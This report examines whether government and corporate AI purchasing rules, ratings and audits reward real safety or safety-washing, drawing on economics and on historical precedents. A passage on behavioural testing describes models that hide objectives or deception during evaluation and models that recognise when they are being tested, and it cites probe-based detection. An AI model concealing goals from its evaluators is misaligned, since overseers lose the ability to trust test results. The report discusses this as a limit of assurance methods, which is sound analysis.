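# Can purchasing requirements and safety ratings create real demand for safer AI?

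## Why buyers cannot easily see how safe an AI system is

Some governments and companies that buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems now include safety in their purchasing requirements, the conditions a seller must meet to win or keep a contract. Outside organisations have also started to grade, certify and audit AI developers, the companies that build the systems. The hope is that safer products will win more business, which would give developers a reason to make their products safer. The worry is that developers will instead learn to make their products look safe, which usually costs less than making them safe.

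The safety of an AI system is hard to judge from outside, and it involves many different properties. A safety property is any feature of an AI system or its developer that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as resistance to misuse, honest behaviour or tested safeguards. A buyer can check some of these properties in an afternoon. Only the developer can check others, and nobody yet knows how to check a few of them.

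### Hidden quality

The best-known account of this problem, Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), is about used cars. Someone who has owned a car for a while has a good idea whether it is sound or a "lemon", but a stranger who wants to buy it does not. Since buyers can't tell the two apart, both sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a sound car, who keeps it. The cars left on sale are then worse than average, so buyers offer less, and more owners of decent cars decide not to sell.

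Akerlof's example shows that trade can stop entirely when buyers can't see quality. In it, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should change hands. But at any single price *p* between 0 and 2, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. That average car is worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer. Since this is less than the price whatever *p* is, nobody buys.

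In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent inspection of the companies with the most capable AI systems. They expect a similar pattern in AI, in which careful developers pay for safety work while less careful ones can make much the same claims for less money.

The lemons analogy needs some adjusting because the market for AI systems has not collapsed, and they sell very well. Buyers pay for what they can see a system do for them, but they cannot see how safe it is. In this case, the lemons argument predicts a thriving market in which sellers earn little extra for safety.

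Unlike the owner of a used car, who knows its condition, AI developers often don't fully understand the risks of their own systems. Brundage and colleagues give this as one reason why self-assessment falls short. In Akerlof's model, trade survives when buyers and sellers are equally uninformed, because no seller knows enough to hold back the good cars. But no seller gets a better price for a good car either. Developers' limited knowledge also makes an outside examiner's job harder, because the information may not exist until someone investigates.

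*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) used a small artificial market to test how much partial information about AI systems helps buyers. Participants worked on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each round they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which represented how well it would handle new cases. Participants who saw neither score used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. Seeing only the accuracy score helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though the benefit shrank when lemons dominated the market. Participants who saw both scores avoided the lemons but were still oddly cautious, handing over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

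Even an incomplete score was useful in the experiment, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish safety scores. But the conditions were close to a best case, because the scores were true and sellers could not influence them. Erlei and colleagues point out that real providers have a strong incentive to disclose favorable information and hide the rest.

### Quality that stays hidden after purchase

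Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the effects of hidden quality, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. A guarantee pays out when the product fails. A brand name lets a disappointed customer punish the seller by shopping elsewhere. Both depend on the customer noticing that something went wrong.

Customers often can't judge the quality of what they buy. Economists distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, from experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge after opening the bottle. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. Buyers of credence goods have to rely on the word of the seller or someone else.

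Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that the term now covers two situations. In one, the buyer doesn't know what he needs, as with car repairs and surgery, though he can tell afterwards whether the car runs. In the other, the buyer knows what he wants but never learns whether he got it. For example, tuna from boats that spare dolphins tastes like any other tuna, and electricity from a clean power station works like any other electricity.

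Buyers mostly cannot judge how safe an AI system is, even after using it. A hospital may want a chatbot that refuses to help anyone make a pathogen, but years of using it to book appointments will not reveal whether it would refuse. Buyers also cannot see much of the developer's conduct, such as how well it guards its models against theft or what it does with powerful systems before releasing them. Brundage and colleagues argue that evidence on these matters is largely confidential, and that some of it should stay so because publishing the details of a safeguard can help people break it.

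An AI buyer who receives a thick report of safety tests has proof that testing happened but little idea whether these were the right tests. Car owners have much the same problem with repairs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the advice to ask the mechanic to leave the replaced part in the trunk. The old part is evidence that he did the work, but a customer who knows nothing about engines still cannot tell whether the car needed it.

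Some safety properties are easier to check. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) sort claims about AI systems by whether behavioural tests, which look only at what a system does, can support them. They think such tests are good enough for robustness (whether a system holds up under specified kinds of difficult input) and for limits on bias. The tests can also show that a dangerous capability is present. A buyer with enough money and time could run these tests or pay someone to run them.

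Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot establish that something is absent from a model, such as hidden objectives or deception. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, makes this a practical problem as well as a logical one. The argument seems right about absences, but testing is still useful because a failed test is evidence of a problem with the product.

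Examining a model's internal activity can help detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which probes, simple detectors that read this activity, caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the probes needed access to the model's inner workings, which independent examiners don't have under current rules. These safety properties therefore remain credence qualities, meaning that buyers can't verify them even after purchase.

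Legal liability might protect buyers who cannot judge safety themselves, but it depends on someone noticing a failure. Dulleck and colleagues ran a market experiment with 936 participants, some playing sellers who knew what each customer needed and some playing the customers. Making sellers liable for inadequate treatment improved the results a great deal, while letting customers verify what they had received or letting sellers build a reputation did little. Competition lowered prices, but without liability sellers often still provided too little. These results come from a market like car repair, where the customer can see that the problem persists. Liability should therefore work better for an AI system that gives a customer wrong answers than for one whose safeguard against weapons misuse is weak, at least until somebody gets hurt and can trace the harm.

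### Whose safety the buyer pays for

Even if buyers could see everything, they would still face a different problem, which is that buyer-side safety differs from public safety benefit. Buyer-side safety is protection from harms to the buyer, such as leaked data or wrong answers. Public safety benefit covers harms to people outside the sale, for example when criminals use a system to attack a third party or when a developer loses control of a system.

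Suppose a safeguard adds $30 to the price of an AI system. It reduces the buyer's expected losses (the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability) by $10 and strangers' expected losses by $90. Society benefits overall, because $30 of spending prevents $100 in expected losses. A self-interested buyer would still decline the safeguard, because it saves them only $10. Even a perfectly accurate safety rating would not change that decision, because the buyer already understands the product and would pay at most $10 for the safeguard.

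A government buyer, by contrast, can choose to count the other 90, because many of the strangers are its own citizens and protecting them is part of its job. It may still choose not to, because the extra 30 comes out of the purchasing official's budget whether or not any stranger benefits. Liability can also lead a buyer to pay more for safety, because if injured strangers could sue and win, the buyer would bear some of their 90.

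A buyer may sincerely write many safety conditions into a contract and still do little to protect the public. A bank that insists on protection for its customer records is buying safety for itself and its customers. It has little reason to ask whether the same system would help a stranger attack a power grid.

### From requirement to response

For a purchase to make AI safer, five steps have to happen in order: requirement, measurement, score, purchase and response. Suppose a ministry wants a chatbot that will not help anyone build a weapon. It puts that requirement in the tender. Someone then measures how well each product meets it, perhaps by sending each one several hundred dangerous requests. The assessor, the person or firm that examines a seller and reports the findings, reduces the results to a score, which may be a grade or a pass. The ministry compares the bids and buys a product.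 Products get safer only in the last step, the response, when the sellers, including those that lost, decide what to do before the next tender.

A purchasing requirement can fail to reward safety at each stage. The tender might require a written safety policy, which a lawyer can write whether or not the product is safe. The safety test might use dangerous requests that the developer has already trained its model to refuse, or two assessors might give the same product different grades. If safety carries 5 marks out of 100 and price carries 60, even a perfect safety score will rarely decide who wins. A seller that wants the safety marks will also compare the cost of improving the product with the cost of improving the paperwork.

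### Who examines the seller, and who pays

Four kinds of evidence turn up in the middle of this chain, and people often talk about them as if they were interchangeable.

| | Who assesses | Who usually pays | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The seller | The seller | Whatever the seller checks before signing |
| Rating | An outside body | Donors or subscribers | Mostly public documents and products |
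| Certificate | An outside assessor | The seller | The items in a written standard |
| Audit | A qualified outside party | The seller | Records, technology and claims, often including confidential material |

An attestation is the seller's own signed statement that it meets a requirement. It is the cheapest of the four. Seth and Sankarapu note that an attestation may satisfy the letter of a statute even though the claim is hard for outsiders to check.

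A rating is a graded score, usually given by a rater the company didn't hire. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), outside assessors scored AI companies' published safety policies against weighted criteria. One developer got 0% for outside verification of its safeguards. Its policy mentioned showing unredacted publications to qualified outside testers, but did not mention having anyone verify the safeguards. Such a rater is independent of the company but sees little that the company hasn't chosen to publish, so a low score may reflect a policy that lacks detail rather than a dangerous product.

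A certificate shows that a product or organisation has passed an assessment against a written standard. An audit is an examination that may lead to a certificate or just to a report. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They want audits of leading AI developers to include deep access to confidential information. They warn of an "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit guarantees more than the auditor set out to check.

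Certificates and audits usually follow a seller-pays model, in which the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. Inside access tends to go to assessors the company pays, while independent assessors often have to rely on public information, such as its website.

### Safety-washing and real demand

Safety-washing means appearing to do more for AI safety than one does. The word comes from greenwashing, which means appearing more environmentally sound than one is. A company can safety-wash without lying, for example by publishing excellent results on an easy safety property and staying quiet about a hard one, or by setting up a safety team and giving it no power over what the company releases.

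Safety-washing is harder to prove than greenwashing. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions, but researchers still disagree about which AI safety work matters most, so an accusation of safety-washing can amount to a disagreement about research priorities. It is fairer to compare what a company claims with what it does. Its motive matters less, because fixing a real weakness helps even if the developer does it only to impress a customer.

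Real demand for safety exists when sellers do safety work that they would not otherwise have done. Compliance alone does not show this. Suppose a ministry's tender requires tests for weapons misuse that bidders already run. Every bidder complies, but none does any additional safety work. If a developer instead moves two engineers from a safety problem that nobody scores to one that the ministry does score, overall safety could improve or worsen. The ministry creates real demand if the developer hires two more engineers because it would otherwise lose the contract, and their work makes the model harder to misuse.

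To tell these cases apart, we have to compare what sellers did with what they would have done anyway. Good evidence would come from similar companies that never sold to the buyer, or from a change in behaviour that begins when the requirement does and is visible in something other than the score. The number of certificates issued can't show what sellers would have done anyway, and neither can a seller's own account of its reasons.

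## What governments and companies require when they buy AI

US federal agencies buy AI under rules that two offices rewrote several times between April 2025 and October 2026. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets purchasing policy, issued two memoranda. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, wrote a standard clause. California began work on its own requirements in March 2026. All of these texts address safety to some extent, but they also cover data rights, political neutrality and the product's country of origin. Often the only check is the seller's own paperwork.

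*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), known as memorandum M-25-22, sets out how agencies should buy almost any kind of AI. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), or M-26-04, followed eight months later and covers large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. GSA released the first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026, and a much-changed version took effect on 19 October. In *Executive Order N-5-26* (State of California, 2026), Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials to propose new conditions for companies that sell to the state.

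| Requirement | Where it appears | What it concerns | How the buyer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training of commercial models on agency data without consent | M-25-22 | Data rights | No check named |
| Preference for American AI | M-25-22 | Origin | No check named |
| System is fit for the agency's purpose | M-25-22 | Performance and buyer-side safety | Tests |
| Truthful answers | M-26-04 | Safety (honest behaviour) | Documents |
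| No ideological slant | M-26-04 | Political neutrality | Documents |
| Notice when safeguards weaken | GSA clause in force | Safety | The seller's own report |
| Government assessments of bias, truthfulness and safety | GSA clause in force | Safety and neutrality | Tests |
| Subcontractors follow the clause | GSA clause in force | Mostly data rights | Attestations and records |
| Policies against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations | N-5-26 (proposed) | Safety and civil rights | Attestations |

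The two memoranda, GSA's March draft and California's order don't require a seller to show that its model would refuse to help build a weapon, or that the developer could keep control of it. An agency could still examine these questions under the GSA clause, which lists "safety" among the things the government may test. But the March draft doesn't define the word, so much depends on what officials decide to measure.

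### Tests that the seller has not seen

M-25-22 contains the most careful instructions for testing. When an agency runs its own evaluation, the vendor should have no access to the test data, because it could train its model to answer the questions. The data should also be as close as possible to what the system will handle in use. For instance, an agency that wants software to sort disability claims could test it on past claims that the vendor has never seen. A good result would then be evidence of how the software will handle new claims.

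Vendors must give the agency enough access and time to finish its evaluation, and contracts must let the agency repeat it regularly, for example every quarter. As an exception, an agency may let the vendor do the testing "when most appropriate", as long as officials monitor it closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce, if practicable. An agency with few technical staff will probably find this exception attractive.

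These tests mostly serve buyer-side safety, because they check whether the system can do the agency's job. M-25-22 requires more for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as someone's civil rights, housing, credit or safety. Contracts for these uses must ensure compliance with minimum risk management practices. These practices protect people from the agency's own use of the system, but do little to stop a criminal from misusing the same model at home.

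Vought's memo, M-25-22, does not apply to intelligence agencies, to AI in national security systems, or to common commercial products with some AI inside, such as word processors. Some of its most useful ideas are optional. For example, agencies can choose whether to make vendors meet a performance standard before they deploy a new version, and return to the old version if the new one fails.

### Truthfulness and neutrality, checked on paper

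M-26-04 carries out an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which President Trump signed in July 2025. Under the order's two principles, LLMs must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete, and they must be politically neutral. The first principle is a safety property, and agencies that rely on a chatbot's answers have good reason to want it. Neutrality is a political requirement, although a buyer might reasonably worry about a chatbot whose answers have an undisclosed slant.

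At a minimum, the agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which describes what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model card or similar document, which often summarises how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles, for which a general inbox is enough

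An agency that wants more assurance can also request the vendor's own bias tests, its instructions to the model and details of its content filters.

Hickok (2026), in *Lawfare*, criticised M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms have a basis in the text. Agencies must obtain enough information from the vendor to judge compliance, and must amend old contracts only "to the extent practicable". M-26-04 does not require them to test anything. Vought wrote it to complement M-25-22, so agencies still have a general duty to test what they buy. But that duty concerns whether the product works for the agency, so an official could meet it without checking whether the model is truthful about subjects outside the agency's work.

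The minimum list probably causes little new safety work. Developers typically write acceptable use policies anyway, and many publish model cards, so a vendor can comply by sending the agency documents it already has. This is the situation described earlier, in which every bidder passes without doing anything different.

The penalties vendors face are more serious than the checks on them. Agencies should identify the requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. Under US law, a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement about a material term can also face a fraud claim. This gives vendors a good reason to describe their models accurately but less reason to improve them, because a vendor that accurately describes a mediocre bias test has not made a false statement.

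A developer deciding whether to change its training methods to suit M-26-04 would also consider that the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### How the GSA clause changed

GSA issued the first draft of its clause on 6 March 2026 and gave the public two weeks to comment. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), the agency planned to add the clause to all existing and new contracts in its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue from which agencies place orders. The draft banned foreign AI systems and components and required contractors to make commercial efforts to keep their systems neutral. If an agency ended a contract because the contractor had violated the truthfulness and neutrality principles, the contractor had to pay reasonable decommissioning costs. The draft did not require a similar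 payment from contractors whose safeguards proved weak.

After objections from industry, GSA published a second draft in June. It replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for models from US companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* identified neutrality as the one area where the June draft was stricter than the first. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had major objections, including to the neutrality terms and the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

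GSA then conceded much of this. The version in force includes changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make an LLM accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. GSA also capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

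Sellers can evidently change a purchasing requirement long before they have to meet it. They may have good reasons to do so. Some of the original terms were hard to follow, and a ban on every foreign component would have excluded many ordinary products. But sellers who comment on a draft have a direct interest in requirements that cost little to meet, and people outside the sale who might benefit from more expensive ones rarely know that the draft exists.

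The final text keeps two safety provisions from March: a duty to tell the government when safeguards weaken, and the government's right to run its own tests.

### Seven days' notice and the government's own tests

The clause in force requires a contractor to notify the government within seven calendar days of any material change that "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". The same duty covers changes that materially increase bias or make the system less truthful or less capable. Customers would otherwise struggle to notice such changes in everyday use.

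The duty does not stop the contractor from weakening a safeguard, and the contractor makes the first judgment about what counts as material. If an update lowers the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses from 98% to 95%, one company might call this normal variation between versions, while another might call it material because the model now answers two and a half times as many such requests (5 in 100 instead of 2).

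Another problem with the March draft was that its seven-day notice period began when the contractor identified the change, so a contractor that never compared the new version with the old one had nothing to report. The draft also let the contractor and the agency rewrite the notice rules for a particular order, but not the government's right to test.

The government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of an LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and anything else it chooses. In the March draft, GSA specified that officials could do this at any time, on the system as government users receive it, with tests they need not show to the contractor. This right could make the notice duty much more useful, because a contractor that stays quiet about a weakened safeguard runs some risk that the government will find out. The final clause also lets the government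 suspend use of an LLM at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the problem.

Writing a right to test into a contract costs little, but using it is expensive because someone has to build the tests, keep them secret, run them after each update and decide what result is good enough. The March draft sets no pass mark. The final clause allows agencies to test but doesn't require it, and developers will quickly learn if agencies never do.

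The results might also stay inside the government. In the March draft, GSA treated its tests and methods as government data that it had no obligation to disclose. Secrecy is useful because it makes it harder to train a model specifically for the test. But a hospital or bank considering the same model would learn nothing from the government's work unless GSA published at least a summary.

Many agencies also buy AI through a reseller, who may know little about how the developer trained the model. Vought recognised in M-26-04 that the information available to an agency then depends on the developer's willingness to help. GSA tried to solve this in its June draft, which would have required the contractor to get attestations from the LLM's developer, its operator, the firm that integrated it and the service provider, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract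 Clause*. Jenner & Block objected that some of these companies might have no contract with the government and might not even know they were supporting one.

The final version requires less. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, also from Wiley, the contractor must make its best efforts to vet subcontractors, pass the clause on to those that work on an LLM handling government data, and keep their attestations along with records of its own checks. It must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. These steps help the government trace who has its data, but are less helpful for finding out how safe the model is, because a subcontractor can sign the attestation without learning anything new about the model.

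Agencies could build a stronger safety condition from existing provisions. Under M-26-04, an agency may use vendors' disclosures to compare bids if it announces this in the solicitation. M-25-22 encourages performance standards for new versions, and the GSA clause includes a right to test. An agency could combine these by requiring a model to pass a secret test of resistance to misuse before the award and again after each major update, and making payment depend on the result. A developer could not meet this condition by sending old documents. The condition would sometimes exclude the model that the agency's staff most want to use, which may explain why officials have preferred to reserve rights rather than impose such a requirement.

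### California's proposed certifications

In N-5-26, Newsom called public procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". The order gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. These certifications would be attestations in the sense used so far, because companies would "attest to and explain" their own policies and safeguards on subjects including child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. Most of the people at risk from these harms are not parties to the sale, so California was at least asking about public safety benefit.

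Governor Newsom's announcement of his executive order sounds stronger than the order itself. Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* describes the aim as ensuring that companies meet strong standards. The order asks for recommendations about certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracting. Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* notes that the order lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts.

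The 120 days ended on 28 July 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed seven weeks later, mentions the March order and its aims but reports no recommendations or new certifications. By then Newsom had turned his attention to regulation. In N-9-26 he asked officials to consider, by 16 November, whether the law should require outside verifiers to work inside large AI developers' laboratories, and whether it should require a verified "kill switch" for the most advanced models. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that he had also signed laws on AI auditors and independent verification organisations earlier in September.

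A state has good reasons to prefer regulation for these risks. A purchasing requirement binds only companies that want the state's business, and a developer can offer the state a carefully configured product while selling a different one to everyone else. A law can cover every product the developer sells in the state. But an agency can usually add a condition to its next contract faster than a legislature can pass a law.

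### A European model contract

European public bodies can use model contract clauses when they buy AI. A group of public buyers and experts supported by the European Commission published an updated set in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. In the full version, the supplier promises the buyer that it will meet requirements from the EU's AI Act on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

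These clauses deal more with safety, and less with politics or origin, than the American texts do. "High-risk" mostly refers to how the customer uses a system, for example to select job applicants or assess benefit claims. The clauses therefore concentrate on people affected by the buyer's decisions, as the American rules on high-impact AI do. They are voluntary, so we can't infer from their existence how many suppliers have had to accept them.

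### When the buyer objects to a restriction

In the examples so far, the buyer wanted safety or at least accepted it, but GSA's March draft also included a term that would have weakened one kind of safeguard. Contractors would have had to license their AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and the systems could not have refused requests because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". Companies could no longer have relied on their own usage rules to turn down a lawful request, though GSA did not ask them to retrain their models. Venable linked this wording to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

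The dispute began when the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's technology for all lawful purposes, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The administration told agencies to stop using the company's technology, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designation is meant to protect government systems from suppliers that might expose them to sabotage or spying.

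The government argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use their tools. No company has been elected to set military policy, and a commander can't safely depend on software whose supplier might object in the middle of an operation. If every supplier added its own conditions, the Pentagon would also have to track dozens of sets of rules. These arguments are serious, and they would apply equally to a supplier whose restrictions were foolish.

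Anthropic replied that current AI systems were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. It also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. An agency can lawfully buy many kinds of data about people, and AI could combine that data into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. If Anthropic is right, "any lawful purpose" permits some harms that legislators never considered.

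The government's arguments justify buying from someone else more easily than they justify the designation. A customer who dislikes a seller's terms can decline them, but a supply chain designation can also affect the company's business with other government contractors. The government could argue that a supplier able to restrict a military system is a risk to that system, but any company that controls its own software updates poses the same risk.

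Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different statute. The litigation continued into the summer.

Even before a final judgment, rival developers could see that a usage restriction might bring government punishment. Here the government treated the restriction as a burden on itself and punished the seller for keeping it, although a government can choose to value protection for people outside the sale. A developer that expects this response has a reason to drop its restrictions, or never write them down, whatever it thinks of their merits. The risk of punishment matters most for restrictions on what the state itself may do, because the people they protect are not the customer.

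Other buyers can apply the opposite pressure. In N-5-26, Newsom directed California's chief information security officer to review any new federal supply chain designation of a company. If the officer finds it improper, the state must keep it easy for its agencies to buy from that company. GSA also removed the ban on refusals from its June draft, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. The version in force still overrides any conflicting contractor policy or terms of service, so a company with usage restrictions has to check whether they conflict. M-26-04 still requires agencies to collect every LLM vendor's acceptable use policy, where a developer would normally put such restrictions.

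### What private buyers ask for

Private organisations often begin with a questionnaire. American universities share one called HECVAT, which has long covered security and privacy and now covers AI too. A supplier might have to explain whether it trains models on customers' data, who can see that data and how it handles a breach. The answers are the suppliers' own statements, and a buyer with hundreds of suppliers can't investigate many of them. Some suppliers also offer a certificate, such as one under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

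Questions like these mostly concern buyer-side safety. A university that loses student records faces angry students and perhaps a lawsuit.

Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, suggests that private buyers borrow from the GSA clause by asking for notice when a model changes, access to its successor and the right to test it. These terms are meant to tie each promise to something the buyer can check. For example, a bank could run its own customer queries on the new model before the old one is withdrawn, and refuse the change if the results were worse. Zava adds that private customers should not assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

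Advice and questionnaires are weak evidence that anyone will pay more for safety. They show what buyers ask or might ask, but buyers can ask about safety without paying more for it. Sales records would be much better evidence if they showed which of two similar products with different safeguards customers chose, and at what price. An experiment could offer purchasing staff the same choice with real budgets. A survey in which managers call safety important would add little, because their answers don't commit them to spending anything.

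The market experiment by Erlei and colleagues comes closer to testing private demand for public safety, but it was about accuracy, which helped the participants themselves. In a real test, companies would have to give up money or performance to get a safeguard that mainly protects other people.

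## Whether purchasing requirements have changed products before

The AI purchasing rules of 2025 and 2026 are too new to show how sellers respond to them. But governments have used purchasing requirements in other areas, and four of those attempts left a useful record. They covered secure operating systems, green buildings, the basic cybersecurity of British companies, and the networks where American defence contractors keep military information.

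### The Orange Book

In 1970 the US Air Force wanted to run classified and unclassified work on the same computer, though some users had no security clearance. A panel of experts had just concluded that no operating system of the time could safely keep the two apart. The military spent much of the next decade paying researchers to build one that could. In the late 1970s the Defense Department decided to grade commercial products instead, hoping that computer companies would build what it needed. Lipner, who reviewed the grading criteria before their release and later created Microsoft's programme for developing secure software, describes what happened next in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

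The department published the criteria in August 1983, in a document that everyone called the Orange Book. It had seven classes, from least to most secure:

| Class | Name | What it required, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users can control who reads their files |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Finer control, a record of who did what, and no leftover data in new files |
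| B1 | Labeled security protection | Security labels that users cannot override |
| B2 | Structured protection | Labels throughout a more carefully designed system |
| B3 | Security domains | A security core small enough to analyse completely |
| A1 | Verified design | Mathematical proof that the design enforces the rules |

In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who may read it. From B1 up, the system also labels each file, for example as "Secret", and blocks anyone without the right clearance from reading it, even if the owner would allow it.

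The evaluation centre, part of the National Security Agency, expected companies to earn a C2 rating quickly, add labels to reach B1, and then start on the systems it really wanted, at B2 and above. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". But by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher, and only three products had reached B1.

Few customers wanted the higher classes. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a consulting firm rather than keep selling it. Commercial customers had no use for the labels, and when the Navy tried them in a military message system, the result was almost unusable. These companies had done real security work because they expected the government to reward it, but too few agencies bought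 the results.

Few products got through evaluation, either. The centre completed two to four evaluations a year from 1984 to 1990. The people who wrote the criteria had worked on the same military projects and agreed on what phrases such as "named objects" meant, but other people did the evaluating, and they often disagreed with vendors about what the phrases covered. One entry on an online forum for these questions defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

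Some of the grades reflected real differences. A draft of the criteria had listed RACF, an IBM security product, as an example of C2, but in 1984 RACF received only C1. People at the time attributed this to its failure to ensure that new files contained no data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought the fix would slow the product down too much. A competing product included this protection and got C2.

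Other requirements produced documents without changing the products. The criteria required little documentation at levels C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on detailed design documents, saying they couldn't understand the products without them. Vendors added staff or hired contractors to write them. According to Lipner, the documents satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the developers building the product.

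In the late 1980s the centre set a lower target and adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Completed evaluations rose to 17 in 1994 and fell to 11 in 1995, although these counts included new versions of products that had already passed. Most vendors had their standard operating system evaluated instead of making a special version for the government. Soon an agency could hardly buy a commercial operating system that had not passed C2, and private customers got the same features without asking for them.

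"C2 by '92" therefore looks like a success, but Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added these features anyway. There was no comparable group of companies without the requirement. At least some of the change would probably have happened without it, because computers with many users need logins and file permissions for ordinary commercial reasons.

The features also did less for security than the government had hoped. In the late 1990s people began to search commercial software for vulnerabilities and publish them, and it became clear that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. By 2014 the American successor to the evaluation centre had concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost. A C2 evaluation could establish that a product had file permissions, but a programming error elsewhere might let an attacker bypass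 them. An AI purchasing requirement could fail in the same way if it required a model to have a safeguard without requiring that the safeguard withstand a determined attack.

### Green buildings in California

Some Californian cities required new municipal buildings to be green, which they usually defined by LEED, a standard from the US Green Building Council that awards points for features such as lower energy use. The requirement did not bind private developers, but Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, asked whether those in these cities took up the standard anyway.

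Simply comparing cities with and without a policy would be misleading, because a city whose council cares about the environment probably also has tenants who will pay more for a green office, so its developers might have adopted LEED anyway. Simcoe and Toffel used three methods to deal with this. They matched cities that had a policy with similar cities that did not. They also used panel data, which follow the same cities over time, so that permanent differences between cities matter less. Finally, they used instrumental variables. This method relies on a factor that makes a city more likely to adopt a policy but does not otherwise affect private construction, and uses only the variation in policies that this factor explains.

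The municipal rules increased private adoption of LEED. They also led local suppliers to invest in expertise, as NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* explains in its summary of an earlier draft. This second effect suggests how a rule about public buildings could change private ones. Developers won't ask for green buildings if no local architect can design them, and architects won't learn the standard if no client asks for it. A city that orders several green buildings gives architects and builders a reason to learn, and private clients can then hire them too.

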